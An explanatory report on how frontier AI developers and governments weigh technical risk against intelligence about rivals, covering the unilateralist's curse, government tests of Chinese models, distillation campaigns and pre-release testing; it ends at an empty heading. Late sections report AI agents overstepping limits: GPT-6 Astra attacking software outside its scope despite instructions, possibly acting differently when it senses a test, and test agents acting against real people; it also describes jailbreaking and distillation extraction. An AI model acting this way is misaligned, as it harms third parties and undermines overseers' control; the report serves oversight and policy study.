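# Technical risk knowledge and intelligence about rivals in decisions to advance AI

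## What does a decision to advance AI depend on?

Frontier developers, also called laboratories, are the few companies that build AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Every few months, one of them could choose whether to begin training a larger model, use a finished one internally, or release it to the public. An advance decision is a choice to train, deploy or keep scaling a more capable system rather than wait. These decisions matter to people outside the company because a capable system with poor safeguards could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and its developers might lose control of it.

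A company can delay training, internal deployment and release separately, so it may keep training while it holds back a release, or the reverse. In November 2026, in one of several pauses that year, Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it had also pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

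The decision right is the power to decide whether a step goes ahead. The companies' own rules give it to their executives. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on most steps. At OpenAI, the leadership decides after a recommendation from an internal Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a board committee. A government could take over the decision right by law, by contract, or by physical control of the machines.

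### The two inputs

A decision to advance AI depends first on how much that step would increase the chance of a catastrophe. Technical risk knowledge is knowledge of that increase and of how the catastrophe would come about.

The second is what would be lost by waiting. Some of the loss comes from the delay itself, since medicines arrive later and revenue doesn't come in. The rest depends on rivals. A developer two years ahead of its nearest competitor loses little by spending six more months on safety work, but one that is only two weeks ahead would lose its lead to a competitor that may be less careful. Rival intelligence is knowledge of how far competitors have come, how fast they are moving and what they intend, whether it comes from spies or from reading their papers.

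A step to advance AI is worth taking now if the losses from waiting would be greater than the harm that waiting would prevent. Waiting prevents harm only to the extent that somebody uses the time to make the system safer.

The effect of waiting is harder to judge than a lead measured in months suggests, because followers rely partly on the leader's work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese laboratories are about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. The Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and adopt efficiency gains that others have already proven. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of fresh models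 to learn from, and the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power would remove a sizable part of the American lead, though probably not all of it. These are one analyst's estimates and the counterfactual is uncertain, but the reasoning implies that a decision-maker needs to know both the current gap and how fast the rival would move if the leader slowed down.

Rivals also affect the first input. If another company has already released an equally dangerous system with no safeguards, one more such system adds less danger than it would alone. Developers call this added danger marginal risk.

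### How the companies' own rules use them

Anthropic's original commitment to pause did not take rivals into account. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the company would pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that pledge with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. It gave a collective action problem as the reason. It argued that the risk to the world depends on everybody's systems, and that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet. Semafor relayed an executive's remarks to TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are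 blazing ahead".

The new rule on rivals, in an appendix, applies when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". In version 3.0, "highly capable" meant able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. When the rule applies, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed to get one, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

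The duty to delay therefore begins only when the company has clear evidence that it is ahead. If it can't tell where its rivals stand, the duty never starts, which favours continuing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack "enough information to determine" whether a given scenario applies, and that it will then rely on its own judgement.

Anthropic's second commitment is to match its competitors, delaying if necessary, if it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can show its risks are contained. The appendix contains no promise to delay if rivals are close and careless. Outsiders would probably most want a commitment for that case, but according to the collective action argument, it is also where a pause by one company does the least good.

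Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, keeps the lead clause unchanged but adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases as well. This addition leaves the decision to Anthropic's discretion, so outsiders can't hold the company to it as they could to the old pledge. Anthropic (2026) had described a similar edit in April as a clarification of what was already true.

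OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) considers rivals when assessing harm. It sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities: High, where a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, where it opens a new one. A clause headed "Marginal risk" covers cases where a rival develops or releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred", it could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

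The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025), and it may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was reworking the whole framework. Two weeks later, however, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework in rating the Astra model Critical for cybersecurity.

Both companies' safety rules take rivals into account, but the two clauses call for different knowledge. Anthropic needs a forecast of what competitors will soon have. OpenAI needs to confirm something a competitor has already done, and its framework refers to "public evidence" about the rival's safeguards. If OpenAI knows too little about a rival, it keeps its safeguards where they are, whereas Anthropic is no longer bound to delay if it knows too little. The documents are voluntary and the companies can rewrite them, so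 they are better evidence of how the companies reason than of what they would do under pressure.

### The unilateralist's curse

According to a well-known argument, decisions of this sort go wrong even when everyone involved means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group of agents who care only about the common good, each of whom can alone undertake an initiative that affects all the others. They showed that if each agent acts on her own judgement of whether the initiative is worthwhile, the group will undertake it more often than is optimal.

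A harmful step becomes more likely as more laboratories consider it, even if none of them becomes more reckless or less competent, because only one has to misjudge the step as beneficial and take it. Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory has a 10% chance of making this mistake. With one laboratory, the harmful step happens 10% of the time. With five that err independently, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten, it is about 65%.

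More generally, suppose the true value of the step is *v* and party *i* estimates it as *v* + *e*ᵢ, where *e*ᵢ is that party's error. Each party acts if its estimate is above zero, so the step happens if the largest error exceeds −*v*. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that a single error is no larger than *x*, and the *n* errors are independent, the step happens with probability 1 − *F*(−*v*)ⁿ. For a harmful step (*v* below zero), this probability approaches one as *n* grows, provided each party has some chance of an error larger than −*v*.

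Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins by comparing the curse to an auction, where the winner may well have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online glossary, gives examples of the curse that include the release of rabbits in Australia, leaks about weapons technology, and the possibility that one country might try to cool the climate alone.

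As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, which would discourage parties from acting alone. The parties could follow a group procedure, deliberate beforehand, or make a habit of deferring to the others. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, emphasises that Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit history does not clearly favour conformity. That is a fair objection to conformity as a general rule. It is a weaker objection to the arithmetic behind the curse, which requires only that the parties can act alone and that their errors are not all the same.

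If every laboratory relies on the same flawed safety test, their errors are correlated, so a tenth laboratory adds little danger and its opinion adds little reassurance. If any party can block the step, the most pessimistic party decides instead, and good steps are not taken. The unilateralist's curse does not depend on bias, the gap between what a party would choose for its own reasons and what would be best for everyone given the same information. Bias does make matters worse, as when a laboratory hurries for money.

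### Knowing different things

The unilateralist's curse assumes that all parties are estimating the same unknown, the value of the step, and that their estimates are noisy. The first assumption matters most here, because the usual worry about decisions to advance AI is that one party knows about the danger and another knows about the rivals.

Suppose two people are deciding whether to drive home over a mountain pass tonight or in the morning. Both look at the sky and guess the chance of snow, but one of them grew up in the valley and guesses better. This is unequal accuracy, because both are estimating the same quantity. They can give her guess more weight or let her decide, and they lose little if the other person says nothing.

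Now suppose the sky is clear. One of them had the car serviced last week and knows that the brakes are worn. The other has read that the pass will close at dawn for a week. Neither is the better judge of tonight's drive, and they can't average their views because they know about different things. Either could choose badly alone, even with correct information and good intentions. The first would wait for morning and leave them stuck, while the second would set off with bad brakes.

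Economists use "private information" to mean information that one party to a decision has and another lacks. The parties' knowledge is complementary when their private information concerns different parts of the question, as with the brakes and the closing road. Here the brakes represent technical risk, and the road represents rivals.

The unilateralist's curse leads parties to act too often, whereas a party with only half the relevant information can err either way. A laboratory that thinks its rivals are closer than they are will go ahead too readily, and one that thinks they are further behind than they are will wait too long. Conformity is also a much less appealing remedy here, because a vote among people who each know one half does not combine what they know. Either someone has to share their information, or the right to decide has to go to whoever would do the least damage without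 all of it. Economic models of authority can help with that choice.

The two problems probably occur together in AI. Several laboratories have noisy and partly independent estimates of how dangerous the next step is, so the curse can affect their decisions. A government may also know something about rivals that none of the laboratories knows.

### Foreign and domestic rivals

A decision-maker has two groups of rivals and learns about them in different ways. For an American laboratory, the first group is other American laboratories and the second is mainly Chinese. Anthropic's clause refers to any "competitor" and OpenAI's to "another frontier AI model developer", so neither distinguishes between the two groups.

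A pause can use up a larger share of a company's lead over some rivals than over others. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that American companies are usually a few months apart at most and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. He therefore called his company's six-week delay "substantial". If "a few months" means three, six weeks is nearly half of a lead over an American competitor, but only an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese models.

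People also fear different things from losing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This argument applies only to foreign rivals. He also asks for legislation to slow all the American companies at once. A government can thus reduce what a company would lose to domestic rivals by waiting, because it can make them wait too. It cannot do this to foreign rivals without an agreement or other leverage, such as export controls on chips.

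Whether a government or a laboratory is likely to know more also depends on the rival. Foreign intelligence services exist to watch other countries, and American law limits what they may gather on companies at home. Laboratories regularly hear about nearby rivals. Staff change employers, and ChinaTalk includes San Francisco house parties among the places where ideas leak out. A government's advantage over an American laboratory, if it has one, is therefore probably larger for information about Chinese laboratories than about other American ones, unless it orders its own companies to report.

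### The common picture

Many people start from the view that laboratories understand the technical risk and governments know about rivals, since a laboratory trains and tests a system before anyone else has access to it, while a government has intelligence agencies. If they are right, a company that bases its decision to pause or continue on its lead is relying on evidence about rivals, which it is less able to judge than the technical risk. A government that took over the decision would have the opposite problem, because it would be less able to judge the technical risk.

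This picture is accurate only if governments judge rivals' progress better than laboratories do, and laboratories judge the danger of their own systems better than governments do. Either claim could be true without the other. The companies' documents support the picture only in part. Anthropic admits that it will often lack information about competitors, which is consistent with the first claim. But OpenAI notes in its framework that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context", so the government is better placed to study at least one technical risk. In their clauses on rivals, neither company names a government as the source of the evidence it calls for.

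## Do governments know more about rivals' progress than laboratories do?

Governments have sources on foreign rivals that laboratories lack. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit informants in foreign laboratories. Export officials see who applies to buy advanced chips. A laboratory can do none of this, but it can see who uses its products and what for. It also hires people who have worked for competitors, and its researchers know what to look for in a rival's papers.

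Governments and laboratories can both test a rival's model. The leading Chinese laboratories often publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone with enough computing power can download and run these open-weight models. Much of the public knowledge about the gap between American and Chinese AI comes from such tests, which require no secret information.

Chip data are an imperfect guide to a rival's progress. A government that knows how many chips a country has can estimate how much training its companies could do, but smuggled chips don't appear in export records. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) describes China using both legal and illegal means to build up its AI industry. A laboratory can also get further with the same chips by learning from somebody else's model.

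### Government tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). It compared them with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

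DeepSeek's safeguards were also much weaker. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique to get round the models' refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A government test like this could supply the public evidence about a rival's safeguards that OpenAI's marginal risk clause calls for.

The Commerce Secretary said the results made it clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI is part of his department, which is some reason for caution, but its later reports describe enough of the method for outsiders to check it.

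CAISI (2026) estimated in May 2026 that a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the American frontier. According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were only about two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of the nine used tasks that are not public, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained on them. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. The gap was wider on PortBench, which CAISI built and has not released, where V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

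CAISI combined the benchmarks using a method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then compared when American and Chinese models reached the same ability.

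The gap in ability that a lag in months represents depends on how fast the leader is improving. If American models gain *s* points of ability a month, a lag of *L* months means a gap of *s* × *L* points, so the gap grows if American progress speeds up while the lag stays at eight months. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times higher.

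A laboratory could run most of these tests itself, but governments have the advantage of testing some models with their safeguards off, so that refusals do not hide what the models can do. The public versions, which competitors can use, have their safeguards on. In July 2026 CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with American models that had been tested without safeguards. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. That same month K3 ranked third in the world on a general index of model intelligence, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. A company that relied on the general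 ranking would have thought K3 a closer rival in cybersecurity than it was.

Government tests can also be slow compared with the decisions they might inform. CAISI (2026) took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and published its findings a month after the release, although the joint test of K3 appeared within a week of that model's release. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish risk assessments within 72 hours. CNAS (2026) also argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do, as well as by how far behind they are. Measuring capabilities would help in assessing danger, but a company deciding whether it can wait would still need to know the lag.

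### Why estimates of the gap differ

Other organisations have estimated different lags. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited that figure in testimony to Congress. In May, Epoch estimated that open models were four months behind.

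| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | V4 Pro, on benchmarks DeepSeek chose | about 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro, across five subjects | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber only | about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Chinese models since 2023, average | 7 months |
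| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models | 4 months |

CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to American models of similar ability, and the two lags in the table are the differences between the release dates.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. V4 Pro appears about two months behind on DeepSeek's benchmarks and eight on CAISI's. On AISI's short cyber tasks, which test one skill at a time, it performed about as well as a model released five months earlier. In AISI's long simulated attack, it did worse than an American model released seven months earlier, which was not the best of its time. AISI treats the long simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

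The comparisons also cover different groups and periods. An average since 2023 can hide a recent narrowing of the gap, and a figure for open models leaves out any Chinese system whose weights are not public. The estimates mostly measure different things rather than contradict each other. Four to seven months is probably the better guide for a company worried about cyberattacks, while six to eight months seems more reasonable for general ability.

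These estimates all use released models, but a decision to advance may depend on what a rival has built and not yet released. The lag between releases equals the true lag, plus the time the Chinese laboratory held its model back, minus the time the American one did. Suppose two equally able models come out eight months apart. If the American laboratory held its model for three months and the Chinese laboratory for one, the true lead was ten months. If the American laboratory released its model at once and the Chinese laboratory waited three months, the true lead was five months.

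An American laboratory knows how long it held its own model before release, but neither it nor CAISI can learn from a benchmark how long a Chinese company held one. Chinese companies sometimes announce a delay. Z.ai said in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Longer delays might go unannounced. The House Homeland Security Committee noted in November that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it imposed such restrictions, public tests would reveal much less, and governments with informants or intercepts could have a large advantage over laboratories.

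### What the laboratories saw in their logs

Laboratories were the first to publish detailed evidence about distillation, one part of China's progress. In February 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each said that outsiders had been using it to extract capabilities from their models, OpenAI in a memo to Congress. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

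Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detail. Three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model, Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic used data attached to the requests to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and to match Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff.

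Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic could see which skills MiniMax wanted, mainly coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic didn't need spies to get this information about an unreleased foreign model, which benchmarks could not have provided.

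Access logs can show what a rival is trying to learn, but not how good its next model will be. They also contain no record of a laboratory that trains without using American models.

The US government issued its own warnings later. On 23 April Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported a warning from Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy. On 8 September, six and a half months after Anthropic's disclosure, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory. They named the three companies that Anthropic had named, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies alleged that since at least late 2024 the six companies had used billions of tokens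 (the small units of text that models process) in requests to American models.

These dates don't prove that the laboratories knew first, because the agencies could have known for months and kept quiet. The House Select Committee on the CCP had also raised the issue long before, in April 2025, when it said it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation.

The agencies may also have learned some of this from the companies. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities. It had described DeepSeek asking Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer Claude had already given. The agencies described the same technique in September, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, which suggests but does not prove that they learned of it from Anthropic. The advisory covered more companies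 than Anthropic's account and included attacks on OpenAI, Google and xAI, so the agencies had information beyond what Anthropic had published.

The more the Chinese companies rely on American models, the less of their lead American companies would lose by pausing. The agencies wrote that distillation formed the core of the six companies' strategy. Helen Toner, a researcher on US-China AI competition and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate in April that there was "strong evidence" of distillation. That evidence doesn't establish how much capability the companies gained, which Just Security treats as uncertain. Anthropic also has an interest in the issue, because it supports export controls on chips and argued in the same disclosure that ignoring distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are. The Chinese government rejects the accusations and says that many AI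 companies use distillation.

### What the intelligence agencies have made public

In their March 2026 annual assessment of threats to the United States, the intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and pointed to its talent, data and government funding, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). These judgements are too broad to help a company choose between a six-week pause and a six-month one. CAISI's unclassified estimates are far more useful for that.

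Congress has seen more evidence than the public has. On 20 November 2026 the chairmen of two House committees released the *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) of the House Select Committee on China, which covers American companies' use of Chinese models. The report followed seven months of work that included classified briefings, company documents and talks with frontier developers, and it has a classified annex. According to the chairmen, the assumption that Chinese models remain "safely six months behind" no longer holds in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity.

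Their public evidence for this came largely from an American developer, which had reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself at about the level of Mythos Preview. Five months before that report, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Because five months is close to six, the example is better evidence that a six-month lead isn't safe than that the lead has collapsed. The annex may contain stronger evidence.

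One of the report's five groups of recommendations covers sharing threat information and strengthening defences. The chairmen also recommend evaluating Chinese models systematically, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). An earlier House proposal called for a government-backed centre where companies could share what they know about distillation. The Straits Times reported in April, in *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun to share such information among themselves.

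The public record doesn't settle whether the agencies foresaw DeepSeek's R1, whose release in January 2025 shook stock markets because investors had not expected a Chinese company to come so close to its American rivals so cheaply. Three months later the House Select Committee put the American lead at probably about three months instead of the "often-cited 18 months", according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. Epoch's seven-month average suggests that the committee's figure was much too low and the older one much too high. But both were public estimates, and the agencies' secret ones could have been better or worse.

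Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). But an agency could be bad at stopping theft and still have a good idea of how far the rival has advanced. Laboratories don't always anticipate a rival's progress either. The Korea Times reported that Kimi K3 took Silicon Valley by surprise.

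Without access to classified material, nobody can judge whether American agencies have sources inside Chinese laboratories, how early they hear about unreleased models, or how accurate their forecasts have been. Historians can now compare Cold War estimates of Soviet weapons with what the Soviet Union actually had, but they cannot yet check AI estimates this way, because secrecy hides the agencies' failures as well as their successes.

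The public evidence therefore doesn't establish that governments know more than laboratories about Chinese progress. Governments are better placed to learn about hidden models and state plans, if their intelligence collection works. They have only a small advantage on models that anyone can download, and the raw evidence of distillation is in the companies' own logs.

### Rivals at home

The case that governments know more is stronger when the rivals are other American companies, and it doesn't depend on espionage. Each laboratory can test its own unreleased models, but normally only the released models of its competitors. A public body that tests unreleased models from several companies can compare them directly. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to develop a voluntary framework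 for such testing, which would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its developer shares it with other trusted partners.

Suppose laboratory A has a new model that is far better than anything laboratory B has released. A may believe it has a three-month lead and can safely wait. If B has submitted an equally good model for testing, the testers know that the lead doesn't exist. They could also learn that B's next model is disappointing and A has more time than it thinks. A testing body could therefore have some of the evidence about American competitors that Anthropic's duty to delay requires, even when Anthropic doesn't have it.

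The testers see only finished or nearly finished models, so they may know little about a training run that starts next month. They see nothing of a model that a company keeps for internal use and never submits. Laboratories may hear about either from new employees or suppliers, though probably only as rumours.

A bill that Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced in November 2026 would require developers to give the NSA access to the most powerful models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA also collects foreign intelligence, so it could compare unreleased American models with whatever it knows about Chinese ones.

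## Do laboratories know more about technical risk than governments do?

A developer can watch a model's abilities change during training, see how its staff use the model before release, and read the records of what went wrong.

In November 2026 OpenAI gave four private evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to some of this material. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can use checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can question the engineers responsible. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Goodfire will examine models during training. Until then, outsiders, including governments, had probably lacked most of this access.

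Laboratories make some decisions to advance AI before there is a finished model for anyone else to test. When a laboratory decides whether to continue a training run or let its staff use a new model, almost all the direct evidence about that model is the laboratory's own.

### What reaches governments

Governments learn about technical risk partly from system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests and safeguards. The developer chooses what goes into them, and the public can read them as soon as officials can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, the day the company released the model, too late to inform outsiders' views on whether to train it. Six days later OpenAI revised the section on alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. It expanded on the limits of its evidence and stated that the absence of observed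 failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Officials who read only the first version would have seen a less cautious account of the evidence.

Testing agreements give governments more information about models than the public gets. CAISI, a centre within the standards agency NIST, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and announced that it had renegotiated the older agreements. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's statement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

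The agreements are voluntary, however. CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model without permission, but it can test an unreleased American model only if the company offers it. If the company keeps training the model after the test, CAISI's results describe an older version.

CAISI is also small. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Outsiders can therefore no longer judge what the government knows, though the government may not know any less.

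The voluntary framework that President Trump ordered in June has the same drawback. The White House finalised it in August to test models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But it did not release the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public can't check what participating companies have to provide.

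Reporting rules cover incidents that tests miss. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published recommended practices for what they call control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant actions without being told to, bypassing its operator's controls. The agencies asked developers to obey existing laws on reporting cybersecurity incidents. Sharing information about control incidents and near-misses with the government remains voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

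National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. The two can overlap, but a laboratory whose agents misbehave without damaging anybody's computers may have nothing to report under cybersecurity law. Laws in California and the European Union require developers to report some serious incidents, but even under a strict duty, developers can report only incidents they have noticed.

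### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which governments may know more about technical risk than laboratories do, because governments have kept the most important knowledge secret for 80 years. A laboratory can test whether its model answers a question about weapons design, but it may be unable to tell whether the answer is correct or which questions are worrying. Anthropic acknowledges that these risks are hard for a private company to evaluate alone because the information is sensitive.

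Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the partnership was more than a year old by August 2025. NNSA staff spent a year probing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The list's classification level allowed them to share it with the company.

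Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. The NNSA could not share its secrets to test the classifier, and Anthropic would not share its users' conversations, so Anthropic generated artificial prompts from examples the NNSA supplied. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled these prompts correctly, and Anthropic used the NNSA's comments to improve it.

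In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right.

These figures also imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, if all the errors were harmful prompts that the classifier missed (0.052 × *h* = 0.038, where *h* is the harmful share). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts, which would make roughly 80 of them harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged nearly 4% of harmless conversations would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. The test therefore can't rule out a false alarm rate of a few per cent, which would matter a great deal in ordinary use, where conversations about nuclear weapons are rare.

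Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a portion of real traffic. When events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A further step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these news conversations as harmless.

The NNSA could not have learned this from the artificial prompts. It knew what a dangerous conversation would contain, while Anthropic knew what people actually ask. Their knowledge was complementary, and all of it concerned technical risk, which people commonly assume only the laboratory understands. The accuracy figures are Anthropic's own and apply to one classifier, but the division of labour is good evidence that a laboratory can't fully assess this risk on its own.

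### What public testers found for themselves

Governments can contribute more than secret knowledge. In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and found two previously unknown flaws. CAISI at first believed attackers could not exploit them, but after further work it produced an attack that succeeded about half the time. This account comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), and a company has little reason to exaggerate how many flaws others found in its product.

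AISI has also measured how models behave, in addition to how secure they are. Before the public release of GPT-6 Astra, it placed the model in a simulation and gave it a security task with a limited scope. Astra completed an attack on software outside that scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0% for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally exceeded the limits after AISI clarified them in the instructions.

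AISI had switched off the safeguards that would normally block such activity. It thinks the main weakness of its results is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. The rates are therefore a better guide to the difference between models than to what Astra would do on the real internet.

The result shows that a public body can measure a model's misbehaviour with its own tests if the developer provides the model. It doesn't prove that OpenAI was unaware of this tendency. AISI drew on earlier incidents to design the tests, and it considers detecting new kinds of failure an unsolved problem. Public testers therefore know better where to look if companies tell them what has already gone wrong.

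Public testers have also lost track of what models were doing. In July 2026 AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks, and later discovered that agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, AISI identified as a possible cause that it had given the agents internet access without telling them exactly how they could use it. A government that took over testing from the laboratories would still face such surprises, although AISI did find this problem itself.

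### What laboratories missed

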